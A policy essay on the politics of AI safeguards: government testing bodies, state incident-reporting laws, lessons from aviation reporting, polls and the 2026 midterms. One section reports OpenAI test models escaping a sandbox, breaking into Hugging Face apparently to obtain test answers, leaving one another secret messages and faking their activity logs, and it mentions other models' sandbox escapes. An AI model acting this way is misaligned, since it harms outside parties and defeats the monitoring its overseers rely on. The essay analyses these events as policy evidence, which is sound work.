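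The UK institute has far more money than the US centre. The Associated Press puts the US centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies around $80 million for the UK. Transformer counts about $15 million for the US centre in 2026 because it includes half of a two-year loan. It reports that the UK institute has more than three times the staff and almost six times as much money, which implies a little under $90 million.

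The UK institute also publishes results for named models. It reports on Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on its website, and it also covers the American models that people use at work and at home. On 1 December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Americans can therefore read a British government assessment of those two models.

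A report that a model can break into a well-defended network draws attention to the danger and to OpenAI, but it does little to show that the institute has made anybody safer. The institute's successes, such as a flaw that OpenAI fixed before release, mostly appear later and in the company's own documents, if at all. People who read only the headlines could reasonably conclude that the testing works but the protection doesn't.

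Britain's experience is also relevant to the American dispute about the White House. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute still publishes, so a testing body can evidently be close to the head of government without being silenced, which gives some support to the optimists. But Leung's role is public and the British government wants the institute to publish, while the American arrangement has neither advantage.

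### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three backed by a law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and to report serious incidents. It lets the Commission demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

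Much of the EU AI Office's work is still private. Under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, developers send the Office reports on their models' risks. They have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. But the Office could become more visible than the British or American body without trying to, because if it fined a large company, newspapers across Europe would name the Office and explain the fine. An institute that depends on voluntary cooperation has no comparable way to attract attention, and might lose its access to companies' models if it sought publicity.

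### How the three bodies compare

The table below scores each body on the three features of policy design that matter most here. "High" would mean that ordinary people come across the feature without looking for it, as customers of American banks do with the deposit insurance sign. "Medium" means that someone who looks will find a lot, and "low" means that even a determined person will find little. The scores are judgments, and another observer might move a few of them up or down a step.

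| Body | Visibility | Traceability | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Low for American models, medium for Chinese ones | Low: companies rarely credit it and its reports to them are private | Low |
| UK institute | Medium: it publishes results for named models | Medium: some system cards list the flaws it found | Low |
| EU AI Office | Medium: the law is public but companies' full reports are not | Medium: an official decision or a fine would name the Office | Low |

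The scores describe what people could find out, which may be much more than they know. People are much more likely to know about a product they use than about the body that tests it. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, 58% of American adults had heard of it, according to a Pew poll that Kraus cites. None of the testing bodies offers anything for people to use, and the American one has changed its name more than once.

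For ordinary voters, the third premise holds for all three bodies. It is weaker for specialists, journalists and legislators, who can follow the UK institute's work reasonably well and could follow some of the American centre's until mid-2026.

A government could raise the first two scores fairly quickly by publishing more and by asking companies to say which flaws its testers had found. Proximity would be much harder to change. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with government crash tests, and one difference is that car buyers can use the results of crash tests. The nearest equivalent for AI is an organisation deciding which model to buy. CAISI signed an agreement in 2026 to help evaluate models for the federal government's own purchasing, and according to Budd's letter, CAISI's published research lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. These buyers have a practical reason to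 care whether the reports continue, but most people who chat with a model at home do not.

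## Incident reporting and the limits on publicity

Officials could let the US centre resume publishing its test results at any time. Incident reports would be harder to make public, because the American laws that require companies to file them also exempt them from public records requests.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

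1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The law reserves this term for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
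4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Companies report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. Under the reporting section, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, a report has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports.

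New York's RAISE Act defines incidents the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A third law, passed in Illinois, uses the same definition.

The EU's AI Act has two reporting systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office, and makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report mainly to national authorities. The law firm Cooley notes that the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that the AI Office's enforcement powers stayed on schedule.

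The second system will probably have little effect for another year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. The same amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office will also receive some serious incident reports under its wider powers.

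| | California | New York | EU, most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
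| What the public gets | Yearly summary, due from January 2027 | Yearly summary, due from January 2028 | No summary required |

In both states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. For other incidents, California gives companies 15 days from discovery to report. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the reporting period begins as soon as a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company there gains less by delaying its investigation. New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones.

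California's emergency office may pass reports to legislators, the governor and the federal government, though even they may get versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Everyone else will have to rely on the yearly summary, which must be anonymised and aggregated. No official summary seems to have appeared yet. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, and its entry in the state's public list of agency reports showed nothing filed as of August (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

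The federal government has not overridden these laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) write in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that Congress has not passed a law pre-empting the states' rules. Both states would let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if it were at least as strict. New York would still get a copy of every report, but California might not.

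### A hack that OpenAI may not have had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested internally how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch software from outside, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test.

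Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already worked through the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that nobody had reported here. They thought each part of the definition of the fourth, deception, was arguable, and that the link to catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy.

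KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That seems to overstate the exclusion, which covers tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

The case for a report also grew stronger after the official spoke. According to Mission Local, an investigation published in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs look a lot like deception to avoid monitoring. The question of catastrophic risk remains open, but a company shouldn't have to settle it before telling the state what happened. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that the law requires companies to know in advance what a report is supposed to help governments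 find out.

KQED and Mission Local both discussed the reporting duty at length, and KQED noted that telling the state is not the same as telling the public. In national coverage, the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* quoted a congressman who wanted mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Fortune (2026) asked whether the attack would finally make policymakers act. These few articles can't show what most readers saw. But where reporters mentioned SB 53, they had to describe a law that had not applied and a state agency that learned about the hack outside its own reporting system.

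The bad publicity did create support for stronger rules. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and OpenAI itself called for the state to expand SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, Governor Gavin Newsom's office recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing, and an emergency power to shut down dangerous models. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

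A visible failure can turn people against safeguards, much as the Challenger disaster damaged NASA, but it can also lead them to conclude that the rules were too weak. That reaction is different from loyalty to the existing system, and here it depended on Hugging Face and OpenAI choosing to speak publicly.

### Why the record fills up with failures

The state will receive less evidence of a safeguard the better it works, because the first three of SB 53's incident categories don't apply when a company's monitoring catches a model before it harms anyone. The company may have to file a report if the monitoring fails and someone dies.

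Suppose a company's protections stop 99 of every 100 incidents that would otherwise do reportable harm. After 100 such incidents, the register contains one entry, and it is a failure. A second company with equally good protections but ten times as much use will have ten entries and look ten times worse. To compare the two, a reader would need to know how many incidents each company stopped, and neither state's law requires companies to report that. (This is separate from the problem in the Bayes example, which arises even with a perfect count of disasters.)

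California's first summary could also mislead people in the other direction. If it listed no incidents, a casual reader might think nothing had gone wrong in 2026, when it may be that little had met the definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", and a summary with no incidents would not resolve that question.

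Public databases avoid the secrecy but have little inside information. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that went public in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors link each incident to published reports. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses software to collect incidents from news articles. Both are free to search and usually name the companies involved. But neither can require companies to disclose anything, and both depend largely on journalists to find the stories first. A rise in their counts may therefore reflect more harm from AI or more news coverage of it.

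A problem caught in testing would rarely reach either database unless the company chose to announce it, as companies occasionally do. The day before OpenAI publicly linked its models to the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model. That model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. KQED points out that silence from other developers doesn't mean they have had no such escapes.

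*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. That definition would include near misses, where most of a safeguard's successes would appear. It would also mean asking companies to volunteer far more embarrassing information, much of which outsiders could not discover on their own. Wei and Heim looked for lessons in how nine safety-critical industries handle reporting. Aviation has probably had the most practice at getting people to admit to near misses.

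### How aviation keeps some reports confidential and makes others public

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. United had warned its own pilots through an internal reporting scheme, but the warning never reached TWA's.

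The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. It works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something that went wrong, with contact details.
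2. Analysts with aviation experience read the account and may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date as proof of filing.
4. It puts accounts without names in a public database, alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons.

A report also gives the person who files it limited protection from penalties. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot filed within ten days, and the FAA has not found another violation by the pilot in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

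The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates aviation accidents and does much of its work in public. Its members brief reporters near the crash site, it publishes the evidence it collects, and it votes on the probable cause of major accidents in open meetings. It names the airline and the manufacturer, and says which agencies should change their rules. But federal law forbids it to release the cockpit voice recording, although it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Courts also can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

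The two systems cover different kinds of events. When a pilot nearly lands on the wrong runway, NASA can learn about it without exposing her, but if she crashes, the public learns who was involved and what the government found. Near-miss reports warn of hazards, and public investigations add pressure to act on those warnings. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB soon reported that airplanes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it. After the NTSB published the figures and issued an urgent recommendation, the FAA restricted helicopter flights there.

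For AI, the equivalent of NASA's system would be an independent body that collected reports of near misses from engineers, testers and security staff, and could not punish them. No American law has created one. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, but the attorney general also enforces the law. An engineer who tells the attorney general that her own mistake let a model out of its sandbox is therefore reporting to an enforcer, much as a pilot reporting to the FAA was in 1975.

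An airline can't negotiate the scope of an NTSB investigation. The equivalent for AI would be a public investigator with a legal right to a company's records. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research came closest in 2026, but OpenAI set its limits. The researchers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident.

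The yearly summaries in California and New York will have neither half of this arrangement. They will be less informative than even aviation's confidential system, which publishes thousands of individual accounts in the reporters' own words.

### Whether publicity would dry up reports

The strongest evidence that publicity could discourage reporting comes from Denmark. Danish air traffic controllers used to file very few reports of their own mistakes. They could face penalties for what they admitted, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory, protected controllers from punishment and made the reports confidential. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

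Denmark changed three things at once, so we can't tell from the increase how much confidentiality contributed. People keep sending reports to NASA's system even though they know strangers may read them, which suggests that people will tolerate a good deal of publicity as long as it doesn't identify them.

Removing a pilot's name from an incident report usually hides her, because she is one of hundreds of thousands, but removing a company's name may not hide the company. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so the details of an incident may identify the developer. An account of AI agents escaping a hacking test and breaking into a site that hosts models could hardly have been about anyone but OpenAI. AI companies can also conceal an incident more easily than an airline can conceal a crash.

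American regulators require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, and they publish the data with the companies' names. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine. Fear of publicity may have contributed to the omission, but Cruise also risked losing its permits, and confidential reporting wouldn't have removed that risk.

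Publicity seems to have prompted some AI incident reports in 2026. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. They may have felt safer disclosing this after a competitor had made a similar admission, or may only then have checked for such incidents. However, Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an earlier incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

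Arnold and Llerena point out that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that speak up attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A legal duty with penalties would reduce that unfairness, because companies that stayed silent would be breaking the law. But they warn that if the duty starts only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company still has a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments. Their remedies include setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies anonymise and aggregate some reports.

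The evidence therefore supports protecting individuals and voluntary accounts of near misses. It gives much less reason to hide a company's name when the company was required to report that its AI system had seriously harmed someone. California already requires companies to disclose many data breaches to the people affected, even though these disclosures also embarrass the companies.

Much of what SB 53 requires companies to report could be made public without making them much less candid. A date, a type of failure and a sentence on the harm would barely help attackers if the company had already fixed the flaw. Regulators would have good reason to withhold employees' names, trade secrets and the exact method of any attack that still worked. For near misses, they might also withhold the company's name or delay publishing it, since companies could most easily leave these incidents unreported.

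Details of what the public body did after receiving the report would improve traceability most. If the emergency office warned other developers about a flaw and two of them found it in their own systems, the office could disclose that without identifying any of the companies. Neither state requires its yearly summary to include these actions.

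## Who defends AI safeguards when they are attacked

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, but they may not mind losing a particular safeguard or do anything to save it. A person can favour rules for AI without having heard of the centre that tests models for the US government, and someone who supports the centre may never write to a senator about it. The second premise is that policies are easier to undo when they lack loyal defenders, meaning people who would notice the loss and act.

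### What the polls measure

Different pollsters have found large general support for AI regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred speed (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In early 2026, 65% of 1,330 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*). In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was moving too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

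Support softens when the question concerns a particular institution. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports a January 2025 poll that asked the same 1,228 people both kinds of question. The institute campaigns on AI policy, but that matters less when comparing answers within one poll.

| What people were offered | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding safety rules for advanced models, instead of no regulation | 73% | 7% | 20% |
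| A law making the US AI Safety Institute permanent | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| A bill to make it permanent and add testing sites, prizes and shared data | 47% | 16% | 38% |

Support falls by 26 points and uncertainty rises by 18 between the top row and the bottom. Part of the drop may come from the wording, since "no regulation" is an unattractive alternative. Still, more people backed the binding rules, which would have created a government board to approve each advanced model before release, than backed the existing institute, which only wrote voluntary standards.

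Even the 56% may overstate support for the institute, because the pollsters explained what it was before they asked. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans favoured authorising the federal testing office in June 2026, compared with 63% and 48% in the earlier poll. The second poll covered likely voters, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But some Republicans may have become more supportive of the office because it was by then part of a Republican administration, and their support could end when the president leaves.

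Few people have probably heard of the centre, since only 74% of registered voters in a Caltech survey had heard of even OpenAI. Awareness and support also seem to have different causes. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the EU's planned AI rules, while support for legal requirements depended more on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's rules were adequate.

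In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 across Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

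People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, which lowers that figure. Where the aims differed, people must have picked safety about 60% of the time, a clear preference but much weaker than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Who would write the rules mattered only about a quarter as much, which implies that people chose government about 53% of the time when the other proposal left the rules to the firms. Americans favoured government, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms.

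Lundgren and Tallberg expect regulation that matches citizens' preferences to last longer. Their experiment couldn't test this, because the proposals were hypothetical and none could be repealed. None of them concerned model testing, incident reports or safety institutes either. People who expected AI to affect them personally did care more about safety, so proximity may matter here, but people who feel close to the danger may still know nothing about the safeguards against it.

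A better measure of loyalty would be whether people noticed that a government had weakened a safeguard and changed their vote because of it. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, came closest with a poll in the California district of Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to make the US centre permanent. Of the constituents surveyed, 56% opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took his position. But respondents were predicting their own votes just after the pollster had raised the subject. Most constituents would otherwise never hear about the change, and those who did would weigh it against everything else they knew about the candidates.

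### Who stopped the ban on state laws

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the budget law that also cut the CFPB's funding. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have opposed the bill if she had. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

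Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the effort to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. Days earlier she had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, that would have shortened it to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. She then withdrew her support for the compromise, saying it could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Tennessee has a large music industry and a law against AI imitations of performers. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to oppose the ban, and so had 17 Republican governors. The governors objected to losing their states' power to make laws.

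Very little of this was meant to protect model testing or incident reporting. California's SB 53 was still a bill in July 2025, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act. Trahan (2026) writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the ban would have erased both laws before they took effect. So people defending children, musicians and state governments also protected two AI safety laws that most of them weren't thinking about.

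The 99 votes also overstate the opposition to the ban. Cruz voted to remove it after his compromise collapsed, but he had not changed his mind about state laws. Trahan recounts that the White House then tried and failed to put the ban into a defence bill, and afterwards ordered the Justice Department to go after states that had passed AI protections. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* described that executive order, issued in December 2025, as a challenge to voters in both Democratic and Republican states, from California to South Dakota.

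The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt child-safety laws. This change was shrewd because fewer people would defend rules on catastrophic risk if Congress exempted the laws that had mobilized defenders in July.

Public opinion would be a weaker obstacle to that kind of law than the polls on the original ban suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, but half wanted states to act only until Congress did, and 20% wanted states to keep their own rules indefinitely. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and a third weren't sure. Many people therefore object to having no rules but would let Congress replace SB 53 if it offered some federal rules in return, though they probably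 couldn't tell a strong replacement from a weak one.

### The institute's defenders in 2025

The US AI Safety Institute had fewer defenders than the state laws when its staff came under threat in February 2025. A month earlier, a majority of respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll had approved of making it permanent, yet the threat prompted nothing like the calls to Congress over health insurance in 2017. The objectors were mostly AI safety groups and Democrats on the House Science Committee, who cited national security and American leadership in technology. NIST dismissed far fewer people than the first reports had suggested, and the institute survived under a new name. There was so little public pressure that it is unlikely to be the reason.

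Some developers wanted to keep the institute. Anthropic had been asking Congress to spend more on NIST's AI measurement work since 2023. In October 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were among more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits that asked Congress to make the institute permanent. In March 2025, OpenAI defended the institute while attacking another safeguard, state AI laws. It proposed to the Trump administration that a reworked institute could serve as companies' single point of contact with the federal government, and that participating companies should get relief from those laws.

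### What voters did in the 2026 midterms

Companies and their investors also spent heavily on the midterm elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. (A super PAC is a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates.) Leading the Future, whose donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

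Their biggest fight came in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. The race was probably as close as any American electorate came that year to voting on a named AI safeguard. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. General support for regulation had led both men to run on it, so voters who cared about the subject did not have to choose Bores.

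In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan, a Democrat who is sponsoring AI rules, sees the results as a mandate for such rules and cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This seems more likely, because people can call an issue a major factor even if they would have voted the same way without it. Voters who wanted to reward the safer party on AI would also have had trouble identifying it. Labow reports that in the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

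The results for the super PACs are hard to interpret for the same reason. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races, most of the money from cryptocurrency and AI super PACs went to losing candidates. Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure was $4.8 million in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. But Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Republican candidates did badly that year regardless of their views on AI.

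Politicians and donors may nevertheless have acted as though voters cared. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics when they faced a backlash from both parties. Democrats bought $4 million of advertising to test anxiety about AI in four swing districts, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less than before.

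The best reason to take the polls seriously is that a minister or senator can fear opinions that voters have never acted on. In Arnold's account of Congress, legislators worry about what voters might do if an opponent told them about a vote. This fear restrains politicians only if someone is ready to tell the voters, and it protects better against a ban on all state AI laws than against a testing centre publishing less than it used to.

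### Why data centres were different

On one day in November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and chose restrictions in 40 of them. These results are evidence that Americans will act on AI.

The harm was local, since residents can see and sometimes hear a large data centre, and it shares their electricity and water supplies. They knew whom to hold responsible, because a council or county had to approve the project. They could also vote on this one issue, as Californians could on the flood bond. There has been no comparable vote on an AI safety institute, so part of the contrast may come from the opportunity to vote. Campaigners also tend to collect signatures where people are already angry.

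Some of the anger may have been about AI more generally. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no AI rules, and 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency standards, with protections for workers. Those standards wouldn't reduce water use or electricity bills. Perhaps a vote on a building site gave people who wanted AI regulated a way to act.

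The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained differences like this by asking who benefits from a policy and who bears its costs. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he distinguished benefits and costs that fall on a small group from those spread thinly over many people, and named the kind of politics each combination tends to produce. The AI examples in this section are additions to his scheme.

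| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: limits on a local data centre | Client politics: the mortgage interest deduction |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: mandatory AI testing and incident reporting | Majoritarian politics: Social Security |

Neighbours and developers both have a lot at stake in a data centre, so both organise. The mortgage lobby faces only taxpayers who each lose a little. Mandatory AI safeguards are the hardest to defend, because a few rich companies bear the costs and each member of the public gets only a slightly smaller chance of disaster.

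Wilson argued that such laws are possible but need a political entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of people who haven't organised, often with the help of a scandal. His model was Ralph Nader, the campaigner whose work led to American car safety laws in 1966, after General Motors admitted investigating him. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, and Bores have played this role for AI. Such laws become harder to defend when the entrepreneur moves on, because the regulated companies are still there. Bores's defeat didn't repeal the RAISE Act, but it means one of the people with the most reason to watch over it won't be doing so from Congress.

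Voluntary testing doesn't fit this category very well, because it is partly a service to developers. It requires little of them and gives them free expert help, and a government that tests a model may be less inclined to restrict it without understanding it. That is why some companies lobby for testing, while incident reporting offers them much less.

### The case for staying unnoticed

If the public defends safeguards so unreliably, they may be better off without its attention. Many hidden policies have outlasted visible ones, and there are several reasons to think AI testing could do the same.

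Publicity for a safeguard reaches its opponents as well as its supporters, and the opponents may care more. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, argues in *Countermobilization* (2023) that policies often energise people who lose by them, or feel threatened by them, more than people who gain. For example, Barack Obama's health insurance law had millions of potential beneficiaries, but its opponents organised first and punished the Democrats in the next elections. An AI safeguard has no such beneficiaries to win over later, and its opponents are few, well funded and already paying attention, as the money spent against Bores shows.

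Publicity can also make a technical question partisan. Democrats and Republicans now give nearly the same answers about authorising the testing office, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI. Few American policies have that advantage. If Democrats made the centre a symbol of their opposition to Trump, it would gain more vocal supporters but probably lose Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

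California seems to offer an example. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The bill became famous as OpenAI, Meta and prominent investors fought it and Hollywood actors campaigned for it. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which attracted much less attention. SB 53 also required much less, dropping the liability rules and keeping mainly disclosure, so companies had less reason to fight it. Getting less attention probably helped SB 53, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the concessions.

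Patashnik's earlier book, *Reforms at Risk* (2008), suggests that a reform can last without being popular. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was widely praised for closing many tax breaks, but Congress added new ones in the following years. Airline deregulation lasted, largely because airlines had reorganised their routes and investments around it and the agency that had set fares no longer existed. By this reasoning, supporters of AI testing should work to get it into companies' release schedules, insurance contracts and government purchasing rules instead of trying to win over voters.

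Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, similarly recommends proposals that reduce AI risks and also serve goals a government already has. She suggests that work like the UK institute's can appeal to ministers who care about national security or innovation, provided the benefits are genuine. She also wants people to build public interest in AI safety. But her approach would let an institute survive a government with no interest in AI safety, as both the British and American institutes have had to do.

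### Whom quiet politics protects

The weakness in this case is that low public attention helps whichever interest is best organised, and that is not the public interest in AI safety. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied hostile takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He found that when voters weren't paying attention, company managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. Politicians deferred to the managers' expertise and left much of the detail to working groups in which managers were well represented. These advantages mattered less when an issue became prominent and politicians had to worry about voters.

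A quiet safeguard is likely to last as long as businesses want it, and in the form they want. Businesses want the mortgage deduction. They also wanted Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, which manufacturers defended when the government tried to end it in 2025.

The American testing centre has fared much as Culpepper's account would predict. In 2026 it expanded the private testing that developers had asked for but stopped publishing model reports, which no developer needs. Nobody has shown that companies asked for the pause, and the administration had its own reasons for secrecy. But companies that will lobby to keep the centre open have no obvious reason to lobby for it to publish what it finds about them.

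The moratorium is a harder case for the advocates of silence, because the attackers relied on silence and the state laws would not have survived if their defenders had kept quiet too. The House passed the ban inside a very long budget bill, but it failed after governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups drew attention to it.

Public attention also has limits. Public approval did not protect most of the CFPB's work. Attention also depends on people recognising the issue, as they did with a ban on every state AI law but would not with a cut in the number of models tested. AI companies also differ from one another more than Culpepper's managers did. Anthropic funds some of the loudest support for stronger rules. This gives the safeguards an organised defender, though its interests could change and the White House has been hostile to it.

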